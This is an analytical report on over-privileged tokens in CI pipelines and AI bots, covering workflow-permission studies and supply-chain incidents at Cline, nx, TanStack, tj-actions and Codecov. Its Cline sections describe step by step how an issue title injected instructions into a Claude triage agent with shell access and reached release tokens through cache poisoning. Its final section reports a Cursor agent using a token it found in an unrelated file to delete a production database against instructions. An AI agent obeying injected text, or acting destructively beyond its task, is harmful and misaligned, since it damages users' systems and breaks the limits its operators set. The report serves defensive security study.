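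GitHub recommends using a service account or a deploy key, which is limited to a single repository, instead of a person's own credentials. This keeps a maintainer's other projects out of the bot's reach. But a service account can accumulate rights too. If a project uses one account and one broad token for labelling and later for releases, the labelling bot gains the right to release software without anyone editing its workflow. Tymshare's compiler likewise gained the right to overwrite the bills without anyone editing the compiler.

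Nx's `publish.yml` workflow used one npm token for official releases, scheduled canary releases (early versions for testing) and test releases of individual pull requests. The maintainers stored the token as a repository secret, so any workflow on any branch could use it. They required pull requests for changes to the main branch, but that rule didn't cover new branches. Anyone who could write to the repository could create a branch with an altered build script and run the release workflow on it, with the npm token in the same job. Houwing explains that the job that copied pull request titles had a token with enough access to do this.

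Two conveniences, an old default and an easily shared secret, had therefore turned write access into publish access. Nx was not unusual in allowing this. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that any user with write access to a repository can read all secrets configured in it. Houwing recommends storing the npm token in an environment that only chosen branches can use, and says nx appears to have done so since the attack.

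GitHub (2026) acknowledged in March that secrets scoped to a repository or organisation are hard to use safely, especially when one workflow calls another and passes its credentials along. It announced plans to let maintainers tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, and to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets.

### Test releases and production releases

Storing a token in the right place doesn't help if the registry gives it too many permissions. Many projects automatically build and publish a nightly version for people who want to test the latest changes. *Clinejection*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, shows why a mistake in the nightly version of Cline, the coding assistant, wasn't necessarily less serious than one in the main product.

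Cline published its editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both registries tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. The token in the nightly workflow could therefore release the production extension. Separate tokens would not have prevented this, because each would have had the same rights.

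npm does let maintainers restrict a token to one package. But Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package, so the token for one could publish the other. The registries had chosen how finely a token could be restricted, and Cline had chosen to share a publisher and a package. The arrangement is simple to run, since a project has fewer names and accounts to manage.

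Cline protected its production releases more carefully than its nightly ones. It told adnanthekhan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, and the production workflow didn't load files from the cache. The nightly workflow ran on a schedule and did load cached files. Anyone who stole the nightly credentials could publish directly to the registry, bypassing the production workflow's checks. In February 2026, someone used an exposed npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

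A reviewer reading Cline's nightly workflow would have seen the names of the secrets and a step that used them to publish a pre-release. The reviewer would have had to look up the publisher at each registry and know how its tokens worked to learn that those secrets also covered the main product. adnanthekhan recommends a separate publisher for nightly extensions and a separate npm package for nightly versions of the tool, with a token that covers only that package.

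Trusted publishing removes the stored token, but it doesn't by itself separate official releases from canary and test releases. If a project publishes all three from one workflow file, as nx did, npm accepts them as coming from the same publisher unless the maintainer also requires an environment that only official releases can use.

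## What scans of public workflows and a survey of developers found

Nx and Cline could be unusual cases. Researchers have looked more broadly by downloading hundreds of thousands of workflow files from public repositories and counting the jobs that hold more access than they need. They define excess access differently, and few of them separate bots with reading tasks from workflows that build and release software.

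### Write access as the default

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and called 99.8% of the workflows over-privileged because they could write to the repository when they should only have been able to read it. The researchers reasoned that a pipeline needs to read the code and write to wherever the finished software goes, but rarely needs to change the code.

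That figure mostly reflects GitHub's old default of a write token, which, as Koishybayev and colleagues point out, applied even when an issue or a comment started the workflow. GitLab's pipelines, by contrast, could not write to the code until a developer set up a key for it. The 99.8% therefore shows that almost nobody had changed GitHub's default, not how many workflows had a use for write access. A workflow that needs write access to commit a new version number would apparently still count as over-privileged by this standard.

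Maintainers have been slow to restrict the token's permissions in their workflow files. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin, 2025) compared two versions of each of 18,938 workflows from 5,246 active repositories with at least 100 stars.

| Where the file sets permissions | December 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| Once, for the whole workflow | 9.0% | 15.5% |
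| For individual jobs | 6.3% | 9.5% |

Three-quarters of the files still left the token's permissions to the repository's settings. Huang and Lin excluded workflows added or deleted between the two dates, so their sample probably contains few bots with language models.

A workflow file without a `permissions` block may still have a read-only token, because GitHub changed the default in 2023. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no declaration in 71.2% of its sample and treated all of those workflows as having full write access, which overstates the problem for newer projects. A file that does declare permissions may also grant far too many. The share of files without a declaration therefore shows how often a reviewer has to look outside the file for the token's permissions, but it is only a rough measure of how much access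 the bots have.

Huang and Lin also sorted triggers by how much help an outsider needs to start the workflow. In 589 of the 2024 files, about 3% of the sample, anyone could start the workflow, for example by opening an issue, and the file set no permissions. That was down from 693 two years earlier. These files are the closest match in their data to a triage bot whose token has unknown permissions.

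### Two meanings of "over-privileged"

Moazen and colleagues put the share of over-privileged jobs at 46.3%. That figure doesn't show an improvement on 99.8%, because they measured something else.

In October 2026, researchers collected 12,915 jobs from the most-starred repositories that use GitHub Actions. They estimated the permissions each job should have by looking up what each of its actions needs in a public knowledge base and combining the results. They counted 5,986 jobs as over-privileged, meaning that the combined permissions included one that at least one step didn't need.

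This calculation takes no account of the permissions the job really had. A job can count as over-privileged even if its maintainer has declared exactly the right permissions, because GitHub gives every step the same token. Koishybayev and colleagues instead asked whether a workflow's token could write when it should only read, and ignored how the steps divided the work. The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same job:

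| Job | By the 2022 definition | By the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| One action that labels issues, with the old default token | Over-privileged | Not over-privileged |
| One step fetches the code and another lists a pull request's changed files, with only the read access they need | Not over-privileged | Over-privileged |
| One step fetches the code and another uploads a release, with the old default token | Over-privileged | Over-privileged |

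The labeller in the top row could overwrite the project's code, but it isn't counted in the 46.3% because a job with one step has no other step to share its token with. The job in the middle row can't change anything. Since the 2022 figure counts workflows and the 2026 figure counts jobs, the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

The 46.3% also depends on what the knowledge base contains. Moazen and colleagues classed 3,816 jobs as having a single step, although some had other steps that the knowledge base didn't cover. They had to leave out about 2,900 more. Among the 6,175 jobs with several known steps, 97% were over-privileged. The 97% is less alarming than it sounds because many jobs begin by fetching the code, which requires read access, and any later step that needs no access to GitHub then makes the job over-privileged.

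The researchers also ran 39 of the jobs and recorded each step's requests to GitHub. By their definition, 38 were over-privileged, but the count fell to 14 when they ignored permission to read data that is already public. They chose these jobs for variety, so 14 in 39 is not an estimate for all jobs. Still, the drop suggests that much of the 46.3% is harmless in a public repository.

The researchers found 83 surplus permissions in 42 over-privileged jobs from 20 popular repositories, and rated 49 of those permissions critical or high severity. The main critical permission was write access to the code. These findings don't separate reading tasks from others, so they can't show whether a typical triage job is better or worse than a typical release job.

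### Credentials passed to the pipeline

A job may hold other credentials besides the workflow token. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Ambush from All Sides*, examined 324,672 repositories that use GitHub's pipelines. They started from GitHub's top-ranked repositories, users and organisations, searched for related repositories, and wrote a program to read the workflow files. Maintainers passed at least one credential to the pipeline in 83,635 repositories (25.76%), two or more in 52,116, and more than five in 16,292. One project used the pipeline as a cloud server and passed it 1,418 credentials.

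These credentials included keys for cloud services such as AWS and Azure, and apparently also the workflow token. In the researchers' example, a maintainer passes that token to a program that checks coding style. The 25.76% is therefore not the share of projects with a stored publish credential.

Pan and colleagues also report that 27.89% of the repositories used ready-made scripts to release or deploy software. They seem to have added the 12.67% that released software to the 15.22% that deployed it, so a repository that did both may be counted twice.

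Their figures are for whole repositories and don't show which job received which credential. A repository may have both a release key and a triage bot without the bot ever having access to the key. The count is therefore better evidence of how many projects have a credential that could be given to the wrong job than of how many have given one to the wrong job.

Huang and Lin found no improvement in how maintainers handled secrets in workflow files. They counted the places where a file used a secret without first putting it in an environment variable, a practice that can expose the secret in a log or to an outside machine. The number rose from 2,345 in 2022 to 2,617 in 2024, though the increase was not statistically significant. Only 52 of the 2024 cases were in workflows that any stranger could start.

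This is a narrow test of good handling. The nx release workflow exposed its npm token to the build commands, but it would still have passed if it did so through an environment variable.

### Why developers leave safeguards out

In *Action Required* (2026), Kubo, Kanei and colleagues scanned public workflows and surveyed developers. They checked 338,812 repositories with at least ten stars, containing 861,680 workflows, for five of the 16 security practices that GitHub recommended. For each practice, they counted only the repositories to which it applied.

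| Practice | What it is for | Repositories it applies to | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODEOWNERS file | Names the people who should review changes to particular files | 338,812 | 7.1% |
| Safe handling of event data | Stops text such as an issue's title from running as a command | 43,516 | 52.9% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | Rates the repository's security | 338,812 | 0.6% |
| Pinning third-party actions | Controls which version of outside code runs | 233,124 | 16.2% |
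| Dependabot for actions | Proposes updates to outside code | 332,928 | 10.7% |

Kubo and colleagues did not measure how many projects restrict the workflow token or handle secrets well. They could see which repositories used secrets but not which others should have, so they had no total for calculating a rate. They also left out practices that depend on settings only an owner can see. Huang and Lin's figures are better evidence on declared token permissions.

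The 7.1% in the table may include projects where nobody has to review changes to workflows, because a repository passed the CODEOWNERS test if its file contained any rule. The test for event data was strict, and a project failed if it placed any event data directly in a command, even a harmless value such as an issue's number. Huang and Lin looked for flaws involving input from whoever started the workflow, such as a pull request's title, and found only 114 in their 18,938 workflows.

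Projects with more workflow files were slightly less likely to handle event data safely or to pin their actions. Each additional file lowered the odds by about 3%, while the number of stars a project had made almost no difference. Adding a bot usually means adding a file, so the projects with the most automation may also have the most trouble keeping it secure.

For the survey, Kubo and colleagues emailed 1,800 developers in July 2025 and received 102 complete responses. Everyone they invited had made at least 50 contributions related to GitHub Actions, and 88% of those who answered owned or administered a repository. The respondents probably knew more about workflow security than the average maintainer.

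Even so, many respondents had never heard of the practices. Among those who didn't use Scorecard, 71.6% said this was because they hadn't heard of it. The corresponding figures were 50.0% for safe handling of event data and 41.4% for CODEOWNERS. Yet 95% of all respondents said they consulted GitHub's official documentation when they set up workflows. In interviews the researchers held while designing the survey, developers had complained that the security guidance was long and hard to read.

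Others thought the practices unnecessary or too strict, including 40.0% of those without a CODEOWNERS file. One wrote, "As single owner, this step is unnecessary." Another, quoted in conference slides by Kubo and colleagues, believed Dependabot could not help because it didn't support C++, but Dependabot can update a project's actions whatever its language.

Developers' main concern about safeguards in general was maintenance. Asked to pick up to three things that mattered to them, 79.4% chose low upkeep and only 37.3% chose a clear effect on the relevant risk. A quarter of those who didn't pin actions to an exact version said upkeep was the reason. In addition, 81.6% did not audit GitHub's logs of Actions events, so most had no routine way of noticing misuse.

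These answers are only indirect evidence about over-privileged bots, because nobody asked the developers why they had left a token's permissions broad. But they make it plausible that developers leave bots with too much access because the bots still work, while narrowing the access takes time and may break them. GitHub told the researchers in November 2025 that their findings fitted its move towards safer defaults, which don't depend on each maintainer's effort.

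### Strangers' text in agentic workflows

Wang and colleagues' study is the closest to the problem of bots given reading tasks. They examined 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions, from 10,792 repositories, to see whether an outsider's text could influence what the workflow did. They call this flaw agentic workflow injection. It takes two forms, and OpenAI's labeller for the Codex repository has both.

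In the prompt-to-agent form, the text steers a model that has tools. In the Codex labeller, an instruction hidden in an issue could lead the agent to misuse the tools and credentials its job provides. The harm happens while the agent is running, and the labels it returns may look normal.

In the prompt-to-script form, the text influences the model's answer and an ordinary script then acts on that answer, so the model needs no tools. In the Codex example, the job that attaches the labels never reads the issue, but the person who wrote the issue can still influence what that job does.

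The harm a manipulated answer can do depends on the script that uses it. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, GitHub supplies the issue's number and the script uses the answer only as label names, so a manipulated answer could do little more than attach the wrong label. But in GitHub's old `summary.yml` template, it could run shell commands. Wang and colleagues count both as prompt-to-script cases.

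#### How they found the cases

The researchers first catalogued 1,033 actions from GitHub's AI-assisted category and from their own searches. A language model read each action's files and documentation and recorded which inputs became prompts, which outputs contained AI-generated text, and whether the action could restrict who started it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

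They then wrote a program that traces text through a workflow file. It starts from anything an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and follows it through variables, steps and jobs. If the text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, the program reports a prompt-to-agent case. Whenever the text reaches a model's prompt, the program also treats the model's answer as open to the outsider's influence and traces it to any script that uses it.

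The program found such a route in 881 workflows. In 362 of them, a check on who could start the model blocked outsiders, which left 519 reports. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injected commands did not count as a check, because the model reads that instruction along with the attacker's text. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and confirmed the other 496.

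| Feature of the confirmed cases | Number of the 496 |
|---|---|
| Text comes from an issue's title or body | 429 |
| Text comes from a pull request's title or body | 50 |
| Text comes from a comment or review | 24 |
| Text comes from a branch name or commit | 18 |
| Prompt-to-agent | 103 |
| Prompt-to-script | 419 |
| Ends in a write to GitHub or a call to its interface | 391 |
| Ends in a shell command or other tool | 307 |
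| Ends in a change to files | 81 |

One workflow can appear in several rows, and 26 workflows have both forms of the flaw. Issues account for the most routes, 429, which fits the popularity of triage and summary bots. An outsider would only have to open an issue to use one of these routes.

#### What "confirmed exploitable" meant

Wang and colleagues describe the 496 cases as confirmed exploitable under their threat model, in which an attacker can open issues, post comments and submit pull requests, but cannot edit workflows or settings. The researchers confirmed each case by reading the workflow and judging that such a person's text could get through, without attacking the project.

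The number therefore counts open routes. It doesn't measure how often a model would follow instructions in the text, because the program assumes that it might. The researchers also acknowledge that some routes could fail in practice, for instance because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

Maintainers' replies give the findings some outside support. The researchers prioritized 187 previously unknown cases in repositories that had stars or had run a workflow successfully. They found no private way to report 102 of these, and formally reported the other 85. Maintainers replied about 26 workflows, 11 of them in repositories with fewer than ten stars, and accepted or fixed 24. Most of the 496 received no response from maintainers.

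The program also missed some cases. The researchers checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised but the program had not, and 13 were real.

The 391 cases that end in a GitHub operation include those where a bot adds a label or posts a comment, which is what many of these bots are for. An outsider who controls which label a bot adds has gained little. The published categories don't separate these cases from ones in which the bot could change code, or show how many jobs held a publish credential. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can reach bots given reading tasks, but much weaker evidence of what they could do next.

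#### Checks on who can start the model

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a maintainer restrict who could start them. This makes the situation look worse than it is, because 301 of the actions turned out not to use a language model, and most workflows rely on a few popular actions. Anthropic's `claude-code-action` alone appears in 5,212 of the workflows, and it has such a check. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives a more useful comparison:

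| Action | Has a check on who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two actions with a built-in check have by far the lowest shares, though the check may not be the only reason. Maintainers may choose `ai-inference` to summarise strangers' issues and `claude-code-action` to answer their own colleagues, and many of the reports came from copies of GitHub's faulty template. But what the action's developer provides still seems to matter a great deal, because maintainers rarely added their own check. Of the 881 workflows with a route for outside text, 335 had an effective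 check built into the action and only 56 had one that the maintainer had written into the workflow.

Triage bots that anyone can start, such as the Codex labeller, get no protection from a built-in check. Their safety depends on what the model and the later scripts can do.

A model without tools isn't necessarily safe. The `ai-inference` action only sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, but it accounts for 79% of the confirmed cases because maintainers passed the answer to scripts that had the tools the model lacked.

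### What a workflow file can't show

All of these scans work mainly from files that anyone can download, so they miss default token permissions and other settings that maintainers configure elsewhere. Only people with administrative access can see whether a repository lets its workflows approve pull requests, and this setting determines how much harm a misled review bot can do. A bot that uses an app's token may also have more access than its workflow file shows.

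Stored secrets are just as hard to assess, because a scanner, like a human reviewer, can read only their names. Moazen and colleagues exclude stored secrets, personal tokens and OIDC identity tokens from their analysis, so a job that can publish to npm but has only read access to the code could look harmless by their measure.

A scan of each project's default branch can also miss older copies of a workflow. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked 474,490 release branches for flaws that maintainers had already fixed on the default branch, and found the flaw still present in 47.3% of them. Where the fix had removed excessive permissions, 81.7% of the branches that still had the workflow still had them. These old copies matter less for issue bots, which GitHub runs only from the default branch, than for jobs that start when someone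 pushes code to an old branch or opens a pull request against one.

Wang and colleagues' program can miss text that an agent fetches while it runs. They advise maintainers to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. The workflow file then contains no stranger's text for a scanner to follow, but the agent still reads it. This may help if the agent's tools are tightly limited. If they aren't, the workflow could pass the scan without the bot being much safer.

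The scans' most important omission is influence between jobs. Wang and colleagues follow a model's answer from one job to another when the workflow file connects them, but they exclude attacks through caches and artifacts. Moazen and colleagues also exclude cases where a malicious step alters a file that a later step commits with its own legitimate write access. A labelling job that shares a cache with a release job could therefore look harmless. To find the route from the labelling job to the published package, a scanner would have to read both workflows and determine which stored files each job can change or load, and what the registry accepts from the release job.

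## Attacks that began in a low-stakes job

For 50 days, Cline's repository contained a route of this kind, from an issue bot through a cache to a release job. Eight days after Cline closed it, someone used an exposed npm token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that the company hadn't made. The route and the release are both well documented, but the evidence connecting them is weaker.

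### What Cline's triage bot could do

On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow that ran Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue. The bot was meant to investigate the issue and write a first response, saving the maintainers some work. Cline let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent, using a setting also found in Anthropic's triage example. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

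adnanthekhan lists the tools Cline gave the agent. It could read, search, write and edit files, search the web, fetch pages and run shell commands. Reading and searching are useful for triage. The shell was much riskier, because a stranger who misled the model could use it to run a program of their own on the runner.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's token could read the repository and write to issues. Moazen and colleagues rate both permissions low. The only stored secret the job could access was the key for Anthropic's model. A reviewer who compared the token's permissions with the task would have found almost nothing to remove.

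The publishing tokens belonged to other workflows, so the triage job could reach them only through the cache. The job ran on the default branch and therefore shared a cache with the nightly release, which started at about 2 a.m. UTC and loaded saved dependencies. Some accounts get this wrong, including *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, which blames a workflow "misconfigured to have access to the repo credentials".

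The cache was partly protected because nobody can overwrite an entry and the bot's token lacked permission to delete one. But in November 2025, a month before Cline added the bot, GitHub changed how quickly it cleared full caches, and adnanthekhan explains that this made the protection much weaker.

The nightly jobs' publishing tokens also worked for production versions, so a stranger who could write an issue title could in effect publish a new version of Cline to its users.

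adnanthekhan tested the first part of this route on a copy of the repository, using his own model key. In every attempt, the model ran the program that the issue's title pointed to, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. In a later note, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces in part, he says that he did not test on Cline's own repository. He had used the cache technique successfully in other projects, and Cline's post-mortem accepts that the whole route was open.

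### The reports and the wrong token

adnanthekhan reported the flaw privately on January 1 and spent more than five weeks trying to get an answer. Times in the table are Pacific.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage bot |
| January 1, 2026 | adnanthekhan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 | He writes to a Cline developer and gets no reply |
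| January 18 | He messages Cline's chief executive and gets no reply |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| February 7 | He emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| February 9 | He publishes his findings, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells him they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline |
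| February 11 | Cline tells him it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
| February 17, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline releases version 2.4.0, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token |

Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked their work on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't list the exposed token.

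When adnanthekhan forwarded the anonymous email's claim to Cline, Cline had a second chance to find the mistake. It answered that it had finished replacing the credentials. It had also checked every release since December 21 and found that all 41 npm versions matched its source code. The check was good evidence that nobody had published a false version yet, but it couldn't show whether anyone still held a working token.

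Version 2.3.0 contained one change, a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, says the company's monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. The version still stayed available for about eight hours, and Likhith puts downloads at roughly 4,000.

The headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each of those downloads as a separate developer's machine. Build systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so the number of affected developers could be much lower. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), says the release did not affect its editor extensions.

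The attack did much less harm than the nightly job's tokens made possible. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs of its extension, and before February 9 anyone holding those tokens could have released an update to it. Whoever published version 2.3.0 used only the npm token and installed a program that people could remove with one command. Cline has since moved its npm releases to trusted publishing, according to The Hacker News (2026).

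### What nobody has confirmed

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the npm token was stolen. Cline's post-mortem describes the route through the triage bot as one an attacker "could" take, then reports that a third party used the exposed token.

There is some evidence that the thief took this route. In the nightly jobs that failed between January 31 and February 3, adnanthekhan found a trace typical of Cacheract, his own publicly available tool for demonstrating cache poisoning, and he concludes that someone had probably poisoned the cache. He calls the triage bot "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether that person used it.

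*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft "with HIGH confidence" to a GitHub user called glthub-actions, who found adnanthekhan's public test repository before he published his findings. The investigator used Raptor, an AI tool for forensic work on open-source projects. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* identifies an issue opened on January 28 whose title directed the model to code in glthub-actions' copy of Cline.

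The dates fit well. The issue came three days before the first odd failure, and the anonymous email came a week after the last one. But these accounts seem to draw on the same public traces, so their agreement counts for less than if their evidence were independent. A GitHub username also doesn't identify a person. Cline removed its bot workflows for pull requests along with the triage bot, so there may have been another way to reach the cache.

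The attacker most likely got in through the triage bot, but this is an inference. Records of what the triage job ran on January 28, and of where the nightly jobs then sent data, might confirm it or rule it out, but no one has published them. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published two days after the release, states as fact that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw". The AI Incident Database qualifies the claim with "reportedly".

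This doubt affects what the case shows about attackers more than what it shows about authority. Cline's configuration and its own account establish that the bot could reach the publishing tokens, even if the thief obtained the npm token another way.

### A check on pull request titles

The link between the entry job and the stolen token is much stronger in the nx attack. The attack also shows that a stranger's pull request title could lead to a release even with no language model involved.

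Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own post-mortem, that the entry workflow checked whether pull request titles were valid. It handled the title carelessly, so a command in the title would run on the machine.

The nx team learned of the flaw before anyone exploited it but underestimated it. In the advisory text in CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), the maintainers say they "did not fully understand how this would compromise any secrets", because the workflow that checked titles had none. Checking for secrets was a reasonable first step, but they did not also consider what the workflow could start.

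The attackers used the job's write token to run the release workflow on a branch with an altered script, and the script sent them the npm token. They could start that workflow from a program because nx had enabled manual starts so that people could publish test versions of pull requests. GitHub blocks one workflow's token from starting another workflow, with two exceptions, one of which is a manual start.

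Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* gives the dates. The Nx team added the flawed workflow on the afternoon of August 21, 2025, and adnanthekhan warned about it publicly that evening. The team reverted it the next day, within 24 hours of adding it. But according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), copies remained in older branches, where they could still run. The attackers used the flaw on August 24 and published malicious packages two days later.

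Those packages were available for four hours. They searched users' machines for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, tried to use any AI coding tools they found there, and uploaded what they collected to public GitHub repositories. According to BeyondMachines, Wiz counted over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. People install nx about six million times a week, so the packages did far more damage in four hours than the Cline release did in eight.

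adnanthekhan argues that AI agents open an easy way into pipelines that attackers could previously reach only through code contributions, a maintainer's account or similar means. The nx case shows that a title could already be enough. The important difference is in the repair. The nx team could fix its entry point by treating the title as plain data, and its check would still work. Cline's bot had to read the title and act on its meaning, so no similar correction was available. Cline could have removed the shell, and adnanthekhan recommended doing so.

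Strumpflohner says nx's "one critical mistake" was that anyone who gained access to the repository could publish to npm. The project has since adopted trusted publishing and requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. An attack on another project the following spring suggests that the approval matters more than the switch to trusted publishing.

### A job that measured package size

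TanStack maintains libraries for building web applications. One of its workflows measured how a pull request would change the size of the software, so reviewers could notice large increases. On May 11, 2026, an attacker used this workflow to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes.

The workflow's author had tried to make it safe. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that one job built the outsider's code and took the measurement, while a separate job posted the result as a comment. A note in the file said that the measuring job should remain "untrusted with read-only permissions". Security guides usually recommend this design, and it did protect the code in the repository.

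Read-only permissions did not protect the cache, because the runner saves files to it with an internal credential rather than the workflow token. The measuring job also used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which put it in the same cache area as jobs on the main branch. TanStack's release job later loaded its dependencies from that area.

The pull request started several workflows. The ordinary tests waited for a maintainer's approval, which GitHub requires for a new contributor, and never ran. The measuring job, which only produced a number, and a labelling job ran immediately because their trigger bypasses that approval. The post-mortem traces the attack only to the measuring job, which ran the outsider's code, and notes that this trigger is acceptable for tasks such as labelling.

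The altered files entered the cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request so that it appeared to contain no edits, and closed it. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release job, and the job loaded the altered files.

TanStack used trusted publishing and had no npm token to steal, but the malicious code obtained an identity token inside the release job and published directly to npm. The workflow had skipped its publishing step because the tests failed, but npm accepted the packages because they appeared to come from the right workflow on the right branch.

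This also defeated a check that had helped at nx. npm can show provenance, a signed record of which workflow built a package. The malicious nx versions had no such record, so the team could tell they had come from outside its pipeline. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* says the TanStack versions carried valid provenance. The record was accurate because the release job had published them, but no maintainer had approved them. TanStack's post-mortem lists the lack of a review for each publication as a weakness. About six weeks later, GitHub restricted cache writes by jobs that outsiders can start.

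TanStack's account is stronger than the public evidence on Cline because its timestamps connect the pull request, the saved cache and the two release runs. But it is incomplete. The maintainers published it on the day of the attack, and their open questions included whether the measuring job's setup step had saved the cache, which they still had to confirm from a log. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* also identifies the size workflow and its use of the cache as the vulnerability.

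The malicious packages collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from any machine that installed them. They also republished any other packages the victim maintained with the same code. An outside researcher posted a detailed warning about half an hour after the first publication. The maintainers then couldn't remove most of the versions themselves, because npm blocked the removal of versions that other packages depended on, so they had to wait for npm to do it.

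TanStack didn't know how many people had installed the packages. The attack had begun in a job that measured file sizes in TanStack's project. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached its systems the same day. The security firm Mandiant later examined Grafana's logs and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the software Grafana delivers to users.

### When the tool itself changes

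The attackers who targeted nx and TanStack gave a working tool a harmful input. Attackers can also alter a trusted tool that many projects already run. The tool's task stays the same, but the attacker gains access to whatever each project's job can reach.

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a commit or pull request changes, so that later steps can skip unneeded tests. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025, when an attacker obtained a personal access token for the project's bot account. The attacker redirected the action's existing version tags to altered code. Projects that referred to the action by tag then ran the altered code without any change to their own files.

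That code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The action needs at most read access to list files, but it runs on the same machine as the other steps in its job. Limiting its token's permissions would therefore not have hidden a secret that another step used. According to TanStack's post-mortem, the attacker in that incident reused the memory-reading script from this attack, with the original credit still attached.

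Exposure varied widely with the credentials available to the job that ran the action. Projects that ran it with only a short-lived, read-only token lost little, while those that ran it alongside a publishing or cloud credential had to replace that credential immediately. The number of repositories that used the action is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and a reviewer can infer almost nothing about the harm from the action's task.

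An earlier attack on Codecov worked in a similar way. Codecov reports how much of a project's code its tests cover, and customers ran a small script in their pipelines to upload the results. In early 2021, attackers extracted a credential from one of the company's published software images and used it to alter the script. From January 31 until April 1, the altered version intermittently sent the attackers' server the contents of customers' environment variables, where many customers kept passwords and keys.

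A customer discovered the change by comparing the script's checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, with the one Codecov had published. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers, said the attack had exposed the key it used to sign its downloads, though it found no sign that anyone had misused it. Users relied on that key to check HashiCorp's releases, and a script for uploading test statistics had been able to reach it. The Codecov attack happened before language models were common in pipelines, and neither it nor the tj-actions attack depended on misleading a program about its task.

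### An accident with a token for domain names

An over-privileged token can also cause harm without an attack. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its founder was using Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, but it also gave access to delete the production database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

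Railway confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have created a safer token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

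Both could be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act, but he doesn't describe one that could only change domain names. A token limited to staging would have prevented this accident, but one made to manage domains in production might still have been able to delete the production database.

The loss was less serious than Crane first believed. When he wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data from its own systems. It also changed its API so that users can reverse deletions for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

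Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction not to run destructive commands unless asked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model writes it in response to a question and may simply give a plausible story. The deletion itself is better evidence. Crane says the instruction was in place, and the agent still used a credential it could reach.

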